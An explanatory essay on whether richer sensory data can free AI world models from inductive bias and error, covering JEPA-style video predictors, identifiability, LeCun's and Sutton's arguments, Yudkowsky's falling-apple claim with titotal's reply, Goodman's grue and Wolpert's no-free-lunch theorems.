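# Can richer sensory data free AI world models from inductive bias and error?

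## World models, inductive bias and what richer data can mean

A world model is a learned internal model that predicts how an environment will change, often given the actions of an agent such as a robot. Most recent world models learn from video, and some also learn from a robot's joint sensors or from touch. Their builders hope that a system exposed to enough of the physical world will understand it better than a language model can from text. This hope has attracted investment. *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* (Shao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the chip maker AMD announced plans to buy World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's start-up, for $8.2 billion in stock.

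Whether richer sensory data can free world models from inductive bias and error depends on how a learner generalizes from what it has observed to what it hasn't. Rich enough data may rule out every conclusion except the correct one. Or the assumptions that designers build into the learner may still determine what it concludes, however much it observes.

### How a world model learns

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) made the idea influential in modern machine learning. In their work, a large network learned to predict a simulated environment, and a small controller then used that network to learn a task.

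A system from Meta, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues describe in *RoboJEPA* (2026), shows the procedure in a simple form. A frame of video from a robot's camera goes into an encoder, a ready-made network whose settings stay fixed. The encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical vectors. These vectors are the frame's representation, the internal code in which a network holds information about its input. A second network, the predictor, receives the representations of recent frames together with the robot's joint positions and commands, and outputs a guess at the representation of the next frame. The encoder then processes the frame that really came next, and the training program adds up the absolute differences between the guess ẑ and the outcome z:

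L = Σ |ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁|

It then adjusts the predictor's weights, the numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that reduces L. Half of the error signal comes from a harder exercise in which the predictor sees only the opening frames and must continue from its own guesses. Nobody has to label the video, because the next frame serves as the answer. After training, a robot can use the model to plan. It receives a picture of the desired result, and a search procedure looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture. Other world models follow the same cycle but predict the pixels themselves.

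People use the term "world model" loosely. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of system that go by the name: renderers, which output images for human viewers; simulators, which output the state of a scene (positions, velocities, properties); and planners, which output actions.

The term "world model" can also refer to something inside a network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. Its network contains a world model, in their sense, if some simple function of the network's internal activity yields a simplified state of the world, here the robot's position on a floor plan. To exclude trivial cases, they also require, among other conditions, that no equally simple function of the raw camera input yields the position.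 A system that counts as a world model because it predicts may therefore contain no world model in this sense. A lookup table, for example, could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game.

### Inductive bias

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to name the next one. The doubling rule, 2ⁿ, gives 16. But the formula n² − n + 2 also yields 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 14. This second formula arises naturally in geometry. According to MathWorld's *Plane Division by Circles*, it gives the largest number of regions into which n circles can divide a plane.

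Other candidates include 2ⁿ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), which starts 2, 4, 8 for every value of c. Its fourth term is 16 + 6c, which can be any number, so someone who answers 16 has used something besides the three numbers.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. The definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) connects it with David Hume's question of what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed, and credits Mitchell with a proof that a learner without such a bias cannot do better than memorise.

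"Bias" is a neutral term here. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that at least one of the generalisations that fit the data always gets every new case wrong. A learner biased towards that generalisation does no better than one that declines to answer, and arguably does worse. Mitchell's argument shows that learners need some bias, but not which bias suits the world they are in.

Bayesian learners, which revise probabilities as evidence arrives, have an explicit inductive bias called a prior, which is the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing the data. Suppose a learner gives doubling a prior of 0.9 and the circle formula a prior of 0.1. Seeing 2, 4, 8 leaves the odds at nine to one, because both rules predict those numbers with certainty. If the fourth number is 14, it rules out doubling and leaves the circle formula, despite its lower prior. If the circle formula's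 prior had been zero, no data could have raised its probability. Neural networks have no such table of probabilities, so researchers have to infer their biases from how they are built and how they behave.

### Where bias enters a network

The best-known source of inductive bias is architecture, the arrangement of a network's computations. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which amounts to assuming that a thing looks the same wherever it appears. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) notes that such networks learn to classify images from fewer examples than networks without that arrangement. It also treats the weights a network starts training with as a source of inductive bias.

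Much smaller changes matter too. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models, varying little besides the activation functions, the simple curves through which a network passes its intermediate values. They first tuned the curves on one kind of text, then froze them and trained fresh models, carrying over only 128 numbers. Tuned curves improved results on all seven datasets, but curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language. The benefit vanished when the team tuned the curves on scrambled text, which keeps word frequencies but destroys word order, so the 128 numbers must have captured something about structure.

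Inductive bias also enters through the way input is encoded. In the same study, curves tuned on text fed to the model letter by letter did not transfer at all to language datasets encoded in the usual larger units.

The training objective determines which of a model's omissions count as errors. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) trains a video model to predict representations instead of pixels so that it will follow a moving object and ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Ignoring that detail is reasonable for a robot that moves cups, but a poor choice for a machine that studies leaves.

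Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights, affects which solution a network reaches as well as how fast it learns. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, two classes at a time. Its performance on earlier classes fell much more sharply with the common optimiser Adam than with an alternative called Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not close the gap.

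People also choose the data. Assran and colleagues filtered a collection of 1.4 million hours of online video to resemble several smaller datasets, which raised average accuracy on their tests by 1.4 points. They then froze the resulting encoder and trained a predictor for robots on top of it. The earlier selection of videos acts as a bias on the predictor because it helps determine which differences between scenes the predictor can detect.

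Researchers disagree about how much this matters for large models. The activation-curve experiments used small networks, and Teney and colleagues leave open whether the gains persist in larger ones. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory argues in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that the diversity of the training data limits how well a model can generalise, while architecture and computing power affect only how efficiently it approaches that limit. This claim fits poorly with a result from Meta's robot work, where Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error fell predictably with more computing power when they used one version of their encoder, but not when they used an earlier version.

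### What richer data can mean

"Richer data" can mean at least three things. A dataset can contain more hours of similar scenes from similar cameras. It can be more detailed or cover more senses, with sharper pictures, longer clips, or touch alongside sight. Or it can come from new situations, including interventions, which are actions that set part of a system to a chosen state rather than just observing it.

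*V-JEPA 2* used all of these. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million added 1.0 point to average accuracy on six recognition tasks. Sharper and longer clips account for roughly another 0.7 points, less than the 1.5 points from a larger network. The third kind of data was much smaller, with under 62 hours of recordings of robots together with their movements, but it enabled the system to predict the results of actions and so plan for robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no data. Real datasets seldom grow in only one way, though, and the extra 20 million videos also showed a wider range of things.

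Touch can supply information that video lacks. *Dexterous Tactile World Model* (2026) notes that a hand resting on an object can look nearly identical on video to a hand pressing hard on it. In its tests, a model with vision alone underestimated how far the hands would move by 23%, while the model with touch underestimated it by 9%. In *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), fingertip sensors cut the error in predicted motion by a third on average, and the model no longer lost track of objects hidden by the robot's hand. But *FeelWorld* (2026) reports that unfiltered touch signals disturbed the visual predictions when the hand was touching nothing. The touch data helped most after the designers added a gate that suppresses touch before contact, which builds in an assumption about when touch is relevant.

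### Sources of error, and which data reduce them

A model can be wrong simply because its observations are sparse or noisy. In that case, more of them would bring it closer to the truth.

It can also suffer from misspecification, which means that the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses a learner can represent. A learner that knows only quadratic formulas will fit 2, 4, 8 with n² − n + 2, the only quadratic that passes through all three, and predict 14 next with complete confidence. If the true rule is doubling, the next term, 16, will expose the mistake, but no number of further terms will lead the learner to the right rule, because it cannot express that rule. *RoboJEPA*'s predictor has a similar limit. It returns a single next state for each input, so it cannot represent both possibilities when the same visible scene and command sometimes end with a cup gripped and sometimes with a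 cup dropped.

The remaining problem is non-identifiability. Hypotheses are identifiable when they would produce different data, so that we could distinguish them with enough of it. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem with an object circling a fixed centre, under a pull that either weakens with the square of the distance or grows in proportion to it, as with a spring. Suppose that, in suitable units, both laws give an inward acceleration of 1 at radius 1, and the object starts there at speed 1, at right angles to the radius. Both laws then produce the same circle with the same timing, so even an endless, noiseless recording would not reveal which one is at work.

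Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 does distinguish the two laws. The inverse-square law gives an initial acceleration of 1/4, while the spring-like law gives 2, and by time 0.4 the predicted radii differ by about 0.138. If the instrument's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, Yuan and Liu's formula implies that a judgement from a single release picks the wrong law about one time in four, and a judgement from the average of ten releases about 1.5% of the time. Repeating the release therefore reduces the error, whereas observing more circular orbits would have left the choice at chance. Yuan and Liu also prove that when two different laws yield the same readings in every permitted experiment, neither a longer record nor a larger model can reduce the worst-case error below a fixed minimum.

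More precise measurements do not necessarily correct a world model's errors. If a sensor's sensitivity to distance is unknown, a larger world with a weaker sensor can produce the same readings as a smaller world with a stronger one. Added precision does not distinguish the two, but measuring an object of known size may.

| | Too few data | Misspecification | Failure of identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
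| More of the same | Reduces it | Can expose it, not cure it | No effect |
| Finer data or more senses | Reduces it where noise is the trouble | Can expose it, not cure it | Reduces it if the rival hypotheses predict different readings |
| New situations or interventions | Reduces it where coverage is the trouble | Often exposes it, does not cure it | Reduces it if the rival hypotheses predict different outcomes |

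The middle column shows why observation alone may not be enough. Data can rule out every hypothesis available to a learner, but the right one becomes available only if somebody changes the learner or made it flexible enough at the start. A very flexible learner, however, is left with more hypotheses that fit whatever it has seen.

People who agree on this still disagree about what it means for world models. Some expect that a general-purpose learner with enough observation of the physical world will arrive at a correct model of it, whatever its initial assumptions. Others draw on philosophers' arguments that any body of evidence fits incompatible theories. They hold that a learner cannot interpret data without prior assumptions, so richer data cannot free it from them. A third group thinks the kind of data matters most, and expects more from a few well-chosen interventions than from any amount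 of passive video. Still others deny that a world model has to be true, as long as it predicts well what its user will observe.

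## The view that enough observation will yield a correct model

The most hopeful view is that a learner which observes enough of the physical world will end up with a correct model of it. The best-known supporters of this view each argue for only part of it. Put together, their case runs as follows:

1. The world's regularities, such as gravity and the solidity of objects, leave traces in what cameras and other sensors record.
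2. Sensory data contain more of these traces than text does.
3. General learning methods with enough computing power can find the regularities without people building them in.
4. A model that has a regularity wrong will sooner or later make a wrong prediction, which lets the learner correct it.

Therefore a general learner with enough sensory data and computing power will arrive at a correct model, whatever it assumed at the start.

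Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that the senses supply more data than text does. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argues for general methods over built-in knowledge. He and David Silver also expect agents to correct their errors by acting in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the boldest claim, that a powerful enough reasoner would need very little data.

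### A child's eyes and a language model's text

LeCun spent 12 years at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised more than $1 billion to build world models. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he considers language models essentially a dead end because they cannot predict what their actions will do in the physical world.

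Much of his case for sensory data rests on one calculation. The latest version comes from *World Models*, the slides for that lecture, which share a title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper but have no other connection to it. LeCun starts with a four-year-old child who has been awake for 16,000 hours. The child's optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and he assumes that each carries about one byte a second:

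16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun estimates that a large language model trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read that much text. He concludes that the child has taken in more data than the model. He adds that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour, so a machine could easily be trained on as much visual data as the child has seen.

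Earlier estimates gave the child a much larger advantage in data over the language model. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) assumed ten bytes a second per optic nerve fibre and 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the model. *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025) uses one byte a second per fibre and an estimate for text 4.5 times as large. The child now has only about 1.3 times as much data, and a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would close that gap. Even the lower rate per fibre may be too high. It amounts to 16 megabits a second for both eyes, while other estimates for the optic nerves range from about 1 to 10. At 10 megabits a second, four years of sight come to 0.72 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is less than the text.

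The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that a child's visual data and a model's text are similar in size, but it no longer shows that the senses supply far more. LeCun's argument now depends on what the bytes contain. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers it dense with evidence of how the world works.

A reader replying to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any comparison of the data used by humans and models should include blind and deafblind people, whose intelligence cannot come from abundant visual data, and should count the images that leading models train on as well as their text. LeCun could answer that blind children learn about objects through touch and hearing. But then the number of bytes passing through the optic nerve does not explain why children understand the physical world.

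### Bytes and information

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun argued from byte counts that through the senses "we see a lot more information than we do through language". But bytes measure how much space a recording takes up, whereas information, in the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense, measures how much uncertainty a message removes. An hour of perfectly steady video of a blank wall can fill gigabytes, but a compression program could replace everything after the first frame with an instruction to repeat it.

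Data that resist compression can still be useless. A recording of random static has no pattern to exploit, so it compresses hardly at all, and it contains nothing about gravity. Suppose a learner wants to know which theory T is true and has a recording D that takes up B bytes. Then

I(T; D) ≤ H(D) ≤ 8B

Here H(D) is the average number of bits that the recording needs under the best possible compression. I(T; D) is the average number of bits by which the recording reduces the learner's uncertainty about T. In the earlier example of an object circling a fixed centre, both laws of attraction predicted the same circle, so B could grow forever while I(T; D) stayed at zero.

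LeCun's calculation estimates B, which sets an upper limit on what a child could learn from sight. The argument that observation will lead to a correct model depends on the mutual information I(T; D), and the ratio of I(T; D) to B may differ greatly between kinds of data. For example, a physics textbook of a few megabytes states laws that took people centuries of observation to find.

In the 2025 slides, LeCun notes that researchers can compute only upper limits on the information content of a network's representations, because any calculation has to assume what kinds of dependency exist among the variables. The true content could be lower if the variables depend on each other in a way nobody thought of. The digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often each digit occurs, although a short formula generates them all. How much information a learner finds in its data therefore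 depends partly on which patterns it can look for.

### Leaving out what cannot be predicted

LeCun thinks that only some learners would succeed if they watched enough video. He wants one with a particular kind of objective, which he calls a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *V-JEPA 2*, which predicts representations instead of pixels, is an example.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun explains that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame, and most of the detail in the next frame is unpredictable. LeCun compares the solution, which is to leave out such detail, to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume and leaves out the position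 and velocity of every molecule.

In its basic form, a JEPA trains its encoder and predictor together to reduce the prediction error. This objective alone allows a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder returns the same numbers for every input, the predictor returns those numbers too, and the error falls to zero. *RoboJEPA* avoids collapse by keeping its encoder fixed during training. When the encoder has to learn as well, designers must add something that keeps its output informative. One recent method, SIGReg, pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution that spreads equally in all directions.

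All this is inductive bias, because nothing in the video dictates that a learner should drop what it cannot predict or that its representations should form a round cloud. LeCun has good practical reasons for both choices, but the choices can remove evidence. For example, no observer can predict how pollen grains suspended in water will jitter from one moment to the next, yet measuring how far they drift on average gave one of the best early proofs that atoms exist. A learner that discarded the jitter as noise would have lost that proof.

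LeCun acknowledges this dependence. He tells Manyika that the choice of representation is crucial, citing the planets' apparent backward motion, which is hard to describe until one treats the Earth as another planet circling the Sun. He also accepts the "no free lunch" theorems and concludes from them that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. In his account, learning involves acting as well as watching. He describes eight-month-old babies who repeatedly throw their toys from a high chair, testing whether everything falls.

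His position in 2026 is thus more modest than the argument above. He holds that human-level AI requires sensory data, and that a suitable architecture could learn useful causal models from them. At the end of *World Models*, he asks whether layered JEPAs might produce universal causal models of any complex system, but does not answer. Brown University quotes his forecast that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path towards human-level intelligence.

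### What Sutton would leave out of the learner

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) considers how much designers should build into AI systems. Looking back over 70 years of research, he finds the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers put their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps in the short term. Progress then stalls, and the breakthrough comes from a rival method that uses less human knowledge and far more computation.

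The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 depended on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves as well. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

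Sutton concludes that designers should stop building in ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He argues that these belong to the endlessly complex outside world, and that a learner should discover them for itself. He wants designers to supply "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", by which he mainly means search and learning.

That reduces the bias in the learner but does not eliminate it. Sutton himself observes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which treats every position in an image alike, and certain kinds of invariance. A search method also needs a set of candidates and a score for comparing them, and somebody has to choose both.

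The chess and Go programs in the historical record also had the advantage of starting with the complete rules of the game, so they could generate as much correct experience as their computers allowed. No designer can give a robot the complete rules of the physical world. Sutton's essay is about performance. He wants methods that can find "good approximations", and a model can be a good approximation for playing, recognising or predicting while being wrong about the underlying causes.

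Six years later he and Silver, his former student, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind at the time, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They divide AI's recent history into three periods, which TechRepublic summarises in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* In the first, systems such as AlphaGo learned in simulation. In the second, language models learned from human data. The third began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning by continually interacting with a program that checks proofs.

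Silver and Sutton expect that, unlike chatbots, the agents of this third period will live through long streams of experience instead of short conversations. They will act on their surroundings and observe the results directly, and their rewards will come from the world instead of a person's opinion of what they did. *Learning from experience* (2026) gives examples of such grounded rewards: a health agent might learn from a person's heart rate, a teaching agent from exam results and an environmental agent from carbon dioxide measurements.

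Silver and Sutton's most important argument about bias is that a system that learns to reason from human text also learns the mistakes in that text. A system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton propose that agents do the same. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* notes that this includes using observations to check and revise the agent's reasoning and world model.

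This is the best support for the fourth premise, that wrong models eventually produce detectable errors. Acting exposes many errors that watching would miss, but how many depends on which actions the agent tries and which signals its designers choose to reward. An agent that learns from heart rate has little reason to discover anything that leaves heart rate unchanged. AlphaProof is also an unusually favourable first example, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, whereas a mistaken theory of the physical world can make successful predictions for a long time.

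LeCun and Sutton both have a low opinion of language models, which Sutton expects people to remember as a "momentary fixation", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. But they disagree about what should replace them. In the Brown lecture, LeCun advised his fellow scientists to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, and to use reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted result. Two leading advocates of learning from the world therefore recommend different learners, and they cannot determine which one to build just by collecting more data.

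### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's argument is about how much an ideal reasoner could extract from very little data. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average person is far cleverer than on ours. One night, stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the sequence as a string of bits, which stops after about six weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

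The bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid is either a projection of objects in five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves from cell to cell by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. A third grid lets physicists correct their equations of motion, and later grids mostly confirm the corrected equations. In the end the humans understand the senders' world well enough to take it over.

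Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. In the story's best-known claim, he says that a superintelligence reasoning by Bayes' rule and watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but it would be "under direct consideration". He adds that the superintelligence might guess it from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

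Yudkowsky claims that general relativity would be on the list of candidates. He does not say that three frames would show it to be true, or even make it more probable than Newton's theory.

He supports the claim with a mathematical limit. One additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability that remains. To see why, suppose that each hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates the other 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. On average the bit eliminates

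p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is never more than one half, and reaches one half when p = 1/2. If p is 0.001, a 1 would eliminate 99.9% of the probability, but it comes so rarely that the average is only 0.2%.

If each bit is as informative as possible, 20 bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of about a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky argues that this limit is far above anything people achieve. He has in mind Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. But the limit does not establish how much can be learned from a particular video. Yudkowsky himself notes that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is not correlated with in the worlds the reasoner considers probable.

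titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, took up the claim some 15 years later and asked what the frames would contain. titotal reads Yudkowsky as making a stronger claim than his words require, namely that the superintelligence would rate Newton's gravity as highly probable after three frames and give general relativity a decent probability after one or two. Most of the reply is aimed at that version.

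titotal agrees that the reasoner would learn a great deal from the first few frames. It could work out that the red patch is a solid object moving in three dimensions. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, because each closely resembles the one before. Testing even the simplest law of falling would also take at least four frames. Three frames give three positions for the apple's centre, and a formula with constant acceleration can fit any three positions, just as a quadratic can fit 2, 4, 8.

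More frames would still not show that masses attract each other. titotal imagines two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. By Newton's law the force between them is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational pull between the two apples. Without air, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error in the acceleration.) If one pixel of the video covers a millimetre, that movement is roughly a millionth of a pixel. The video would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which on its face counts against a universal attraction between masses.

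Many other explanations would fit the video equally well. The camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or it might pull on some unseen property similar to electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an enormous mass outside the picture, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. titotal argues that someone has to isolate the relevant variable to choose between these explanations. Henry Cavendish did this in the eighteenth century by measuring the attraction between metal balls with a delicate balance, inside an enclosure that kept out the wind.

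The effects of general relativity are even harder to detect. The historical evidence for the theory included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun. For an apple near the Earth's surface, the theory's corrections to Newton are roughly one part in a billion. An apple released from rest falls about two centimetres during three frames of ordinary video, so the positions predicted by the two theories would differ by less than the width of an atom.

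titotal also reveals that the post's own pictures of an apple and of grass came from computer graphics. The programs that made them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could correctly infer either theory from them as the law behind the images.

Readers who answered titotal mostly defended the broader point about efficiency, and one of Yudkowsky's defenders explicitly declined to defend the three frames. Their best argument was that general relativity, though hard to compute with, has a short central equation, and that a reasoner that had already explored curved geometry might find it about as natural as Newton's law. They also argued that an inverse-square force becomes an obvious candidate once a reasoner knows that space has three dimensions. titotal granted that general relativity may well have been the simplest theory for Einstein, who knew about electromagnetism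 and the constant speed of light, but doubted that it would look simple to a reasoner with only three pictures.

One of titotal's rival explanations, that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, supports Yudkowsky's view. Einstein started toward general relativity by observing that someone inside a small closed room can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. A reasoner that noticed different apples falling at the same rate, and wondered whether its camera was accelerating, would have had the same idea.

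Yudkowsky's claim therefore survives as he worded it. A reasoner with vast computing power could plausibly write down general relativity as a candidate, because inventing an equation takes mathematics more than data. By the same token the apple contributes little, and such a reasoner might have listed the theory before it saw anything. Bayes' rule shows how little the frames would do after that:

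P(Einstein | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton)] × [P(Einstein) / P(Newton)]

The two theories predict the same pixels, so the first ratio on the right is almost exactly 1, and the three frames leave the reasoner's prior odds almost unchanged. Photographs of stars near the Sun during an eclipse would change those odds, as would a long enough record of Mercury's position.

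## The view that no data can be read without prior assumptions

Many philosophers think the falling apple is a typical case. In their view, more than one theory fits any body of evidence, and a learner can choose between them only by using assumptions it already has.

Four arguments support this view. Nelson Goodman's is about the concepts a learner uses to describe its data, and David Wolpert's is about how well learners do on average over all possible worlds. Pierre Duhem, W. V. Quine and Kyle Stanford argue from the logic and history of scientific tests. Norwood Hanson and Thomas Kuhn argue that what scientists observe depends on what they already believe.

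### Goodman's emeralds

Suppose every emerald examined before some time t was green. It seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman challenged this inference by inventing the word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue.

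Every emerald on record is therefore grue as well as green. The observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two generalisations predict different colours, green and blue respectively, for the first emerald examined after t. No stone has to change colour for the grue prediction to be true, because the emeralds still undiscovered at t would have been blue all along. Since the observations don't favour either generalisation, our preference for green must come from somewhere else.

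No rule about the form of a definition can tell us whether to use "green" or "grue" for predictions. The definition of "grue" includes a date, but only because we start with "green" and "blue". Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition includes a date. A green emerald first examined after t would refute this version of the grue hypothesis, but anyone can define another version with a later date.

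Calling green simpler than grue achieves little by itself, because a theory's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. Scorzato (2025) shows in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that any theory, however convoluted, can be written as one very short hypothesis, Ξ = 0, if the symbol Ξ stands for all its hypotheses together. Scott Aaronson makes a similar point about programming in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He imagines a language with no built-in multiplication, whose basic operation is instead F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. Programs that are short in ordinary languages could be long in this one.

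Computer science does limit how far two languages can disagree. If K_A(h) is the length of the shortest description of hypothesis h in language A, and K_B(h) its length in language B, then

K_A(h) ≤ K_B(h) + c

where c is the length of a program that translates from B to A, and is the same for every h. For hypotheses that take millions of bits to describe, a small c hardly matters. But the definition of "grue" takes one line, so the whole difference in length between the green and grue hypotheses is about the size of c. The theorem gives no help in the case Goodman chose.

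Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions than "grue". This describes our habits accurately but doesn't explain why they should work. Quine proposed an evolutionary explanation, arguing that people's sense of which things are alike helped their ancestors survive. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers learners with no such ancestry. Image-recognition networks often rely on patterns that people cannot make sense of, which is one reason a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mistake one object for another. Such networks use categories that no person would have chosen, and these may work very well on the images they learned from.

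According to Scorzato, no solution to Goodman's riddle has won wide acceptance in 70 years. Scorzato proposes comparing the complexity of theories only in vocabularies whose basic quantities can be measured directly, each with a central value and an unbroken range of error around it. Ξ usually fails this test, and Scorzato argues that grue does too.

This reply is promising for machines, because a camera measures light and could report grue only if someone connected it to a clock. A network that receives pixels but no date has to give the same answer to the same picture in any year, so it cannot represent Goodman's grue hypothesis. The people who chose its inputs ruled that hypothesis out before training began. If they add the date to every frame, the network can represent both hypotheses, and the data up to t will fit both equally well. Training would probably still favour green, but only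 because of the network's inductive bias. Leaving out the date is usually sensible, but it is still an assumption, and a model of street scenes built on it will make errors when a city repaints its buses.

### Wolpert's average over all possible worlds

In the 1990s Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved several "no free lunch" theorems about machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six of them and must predict whether the other two are tasty (T) or not (N). There are four possible truths about those two bowls:

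| Truth about the two untasted bowls | Accuracy of a learner that guesses N, N | Accuracy of a learner that guesses N, T |
|---|---|---|
| N, N | 100% | 50% |
| N, T | 50% | 100% |
| T, N | 50% | 0% |
| T, T | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The other two possible guesses also average 50%, and the same is true for any number of unseen cases. With k of them there are 2ᵏ possible labellings. Pick one unseen case and sort the labellings into pairs that differ only in the label of that case. The learner's guess about the case is right in exactly one member of each pair, and so in half of all labellings. Its average accuracy over the k cases is therefore

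(1/k) × (½ + ½ + … + ½) = ½

This proof holds whatever the learner saw in the first six bowls and however it used what it saw. Cross-validation, a standard procedure that picks whichever method did best on held-back data, scores 50% by this measure, as does a procedure that picks whichever method did worst.

Critics object that the proof gives every labelling equal weight. If all labellings are equally likely, the label of each unseen bowl is an independent coin toss, and tasting other bowls reveals nothing about it. The uniform average thus assumes a world in which learning is impossible, so all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert replied that people who use a learning algorithm must show that they do not live in such a world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is instead on Wolpert, who should justify his choice of the uniform distribution.

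They accept a weaker theorem that needs no average. For any learner that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This happens when the true labels of the unseen bowls are the opposite of whatever the first learner guesses. A second learner that happens to guess those labels will be right. So no learner is universal, and every learner that works from data alone has an inductive bias that suits it to some worlds and not others.

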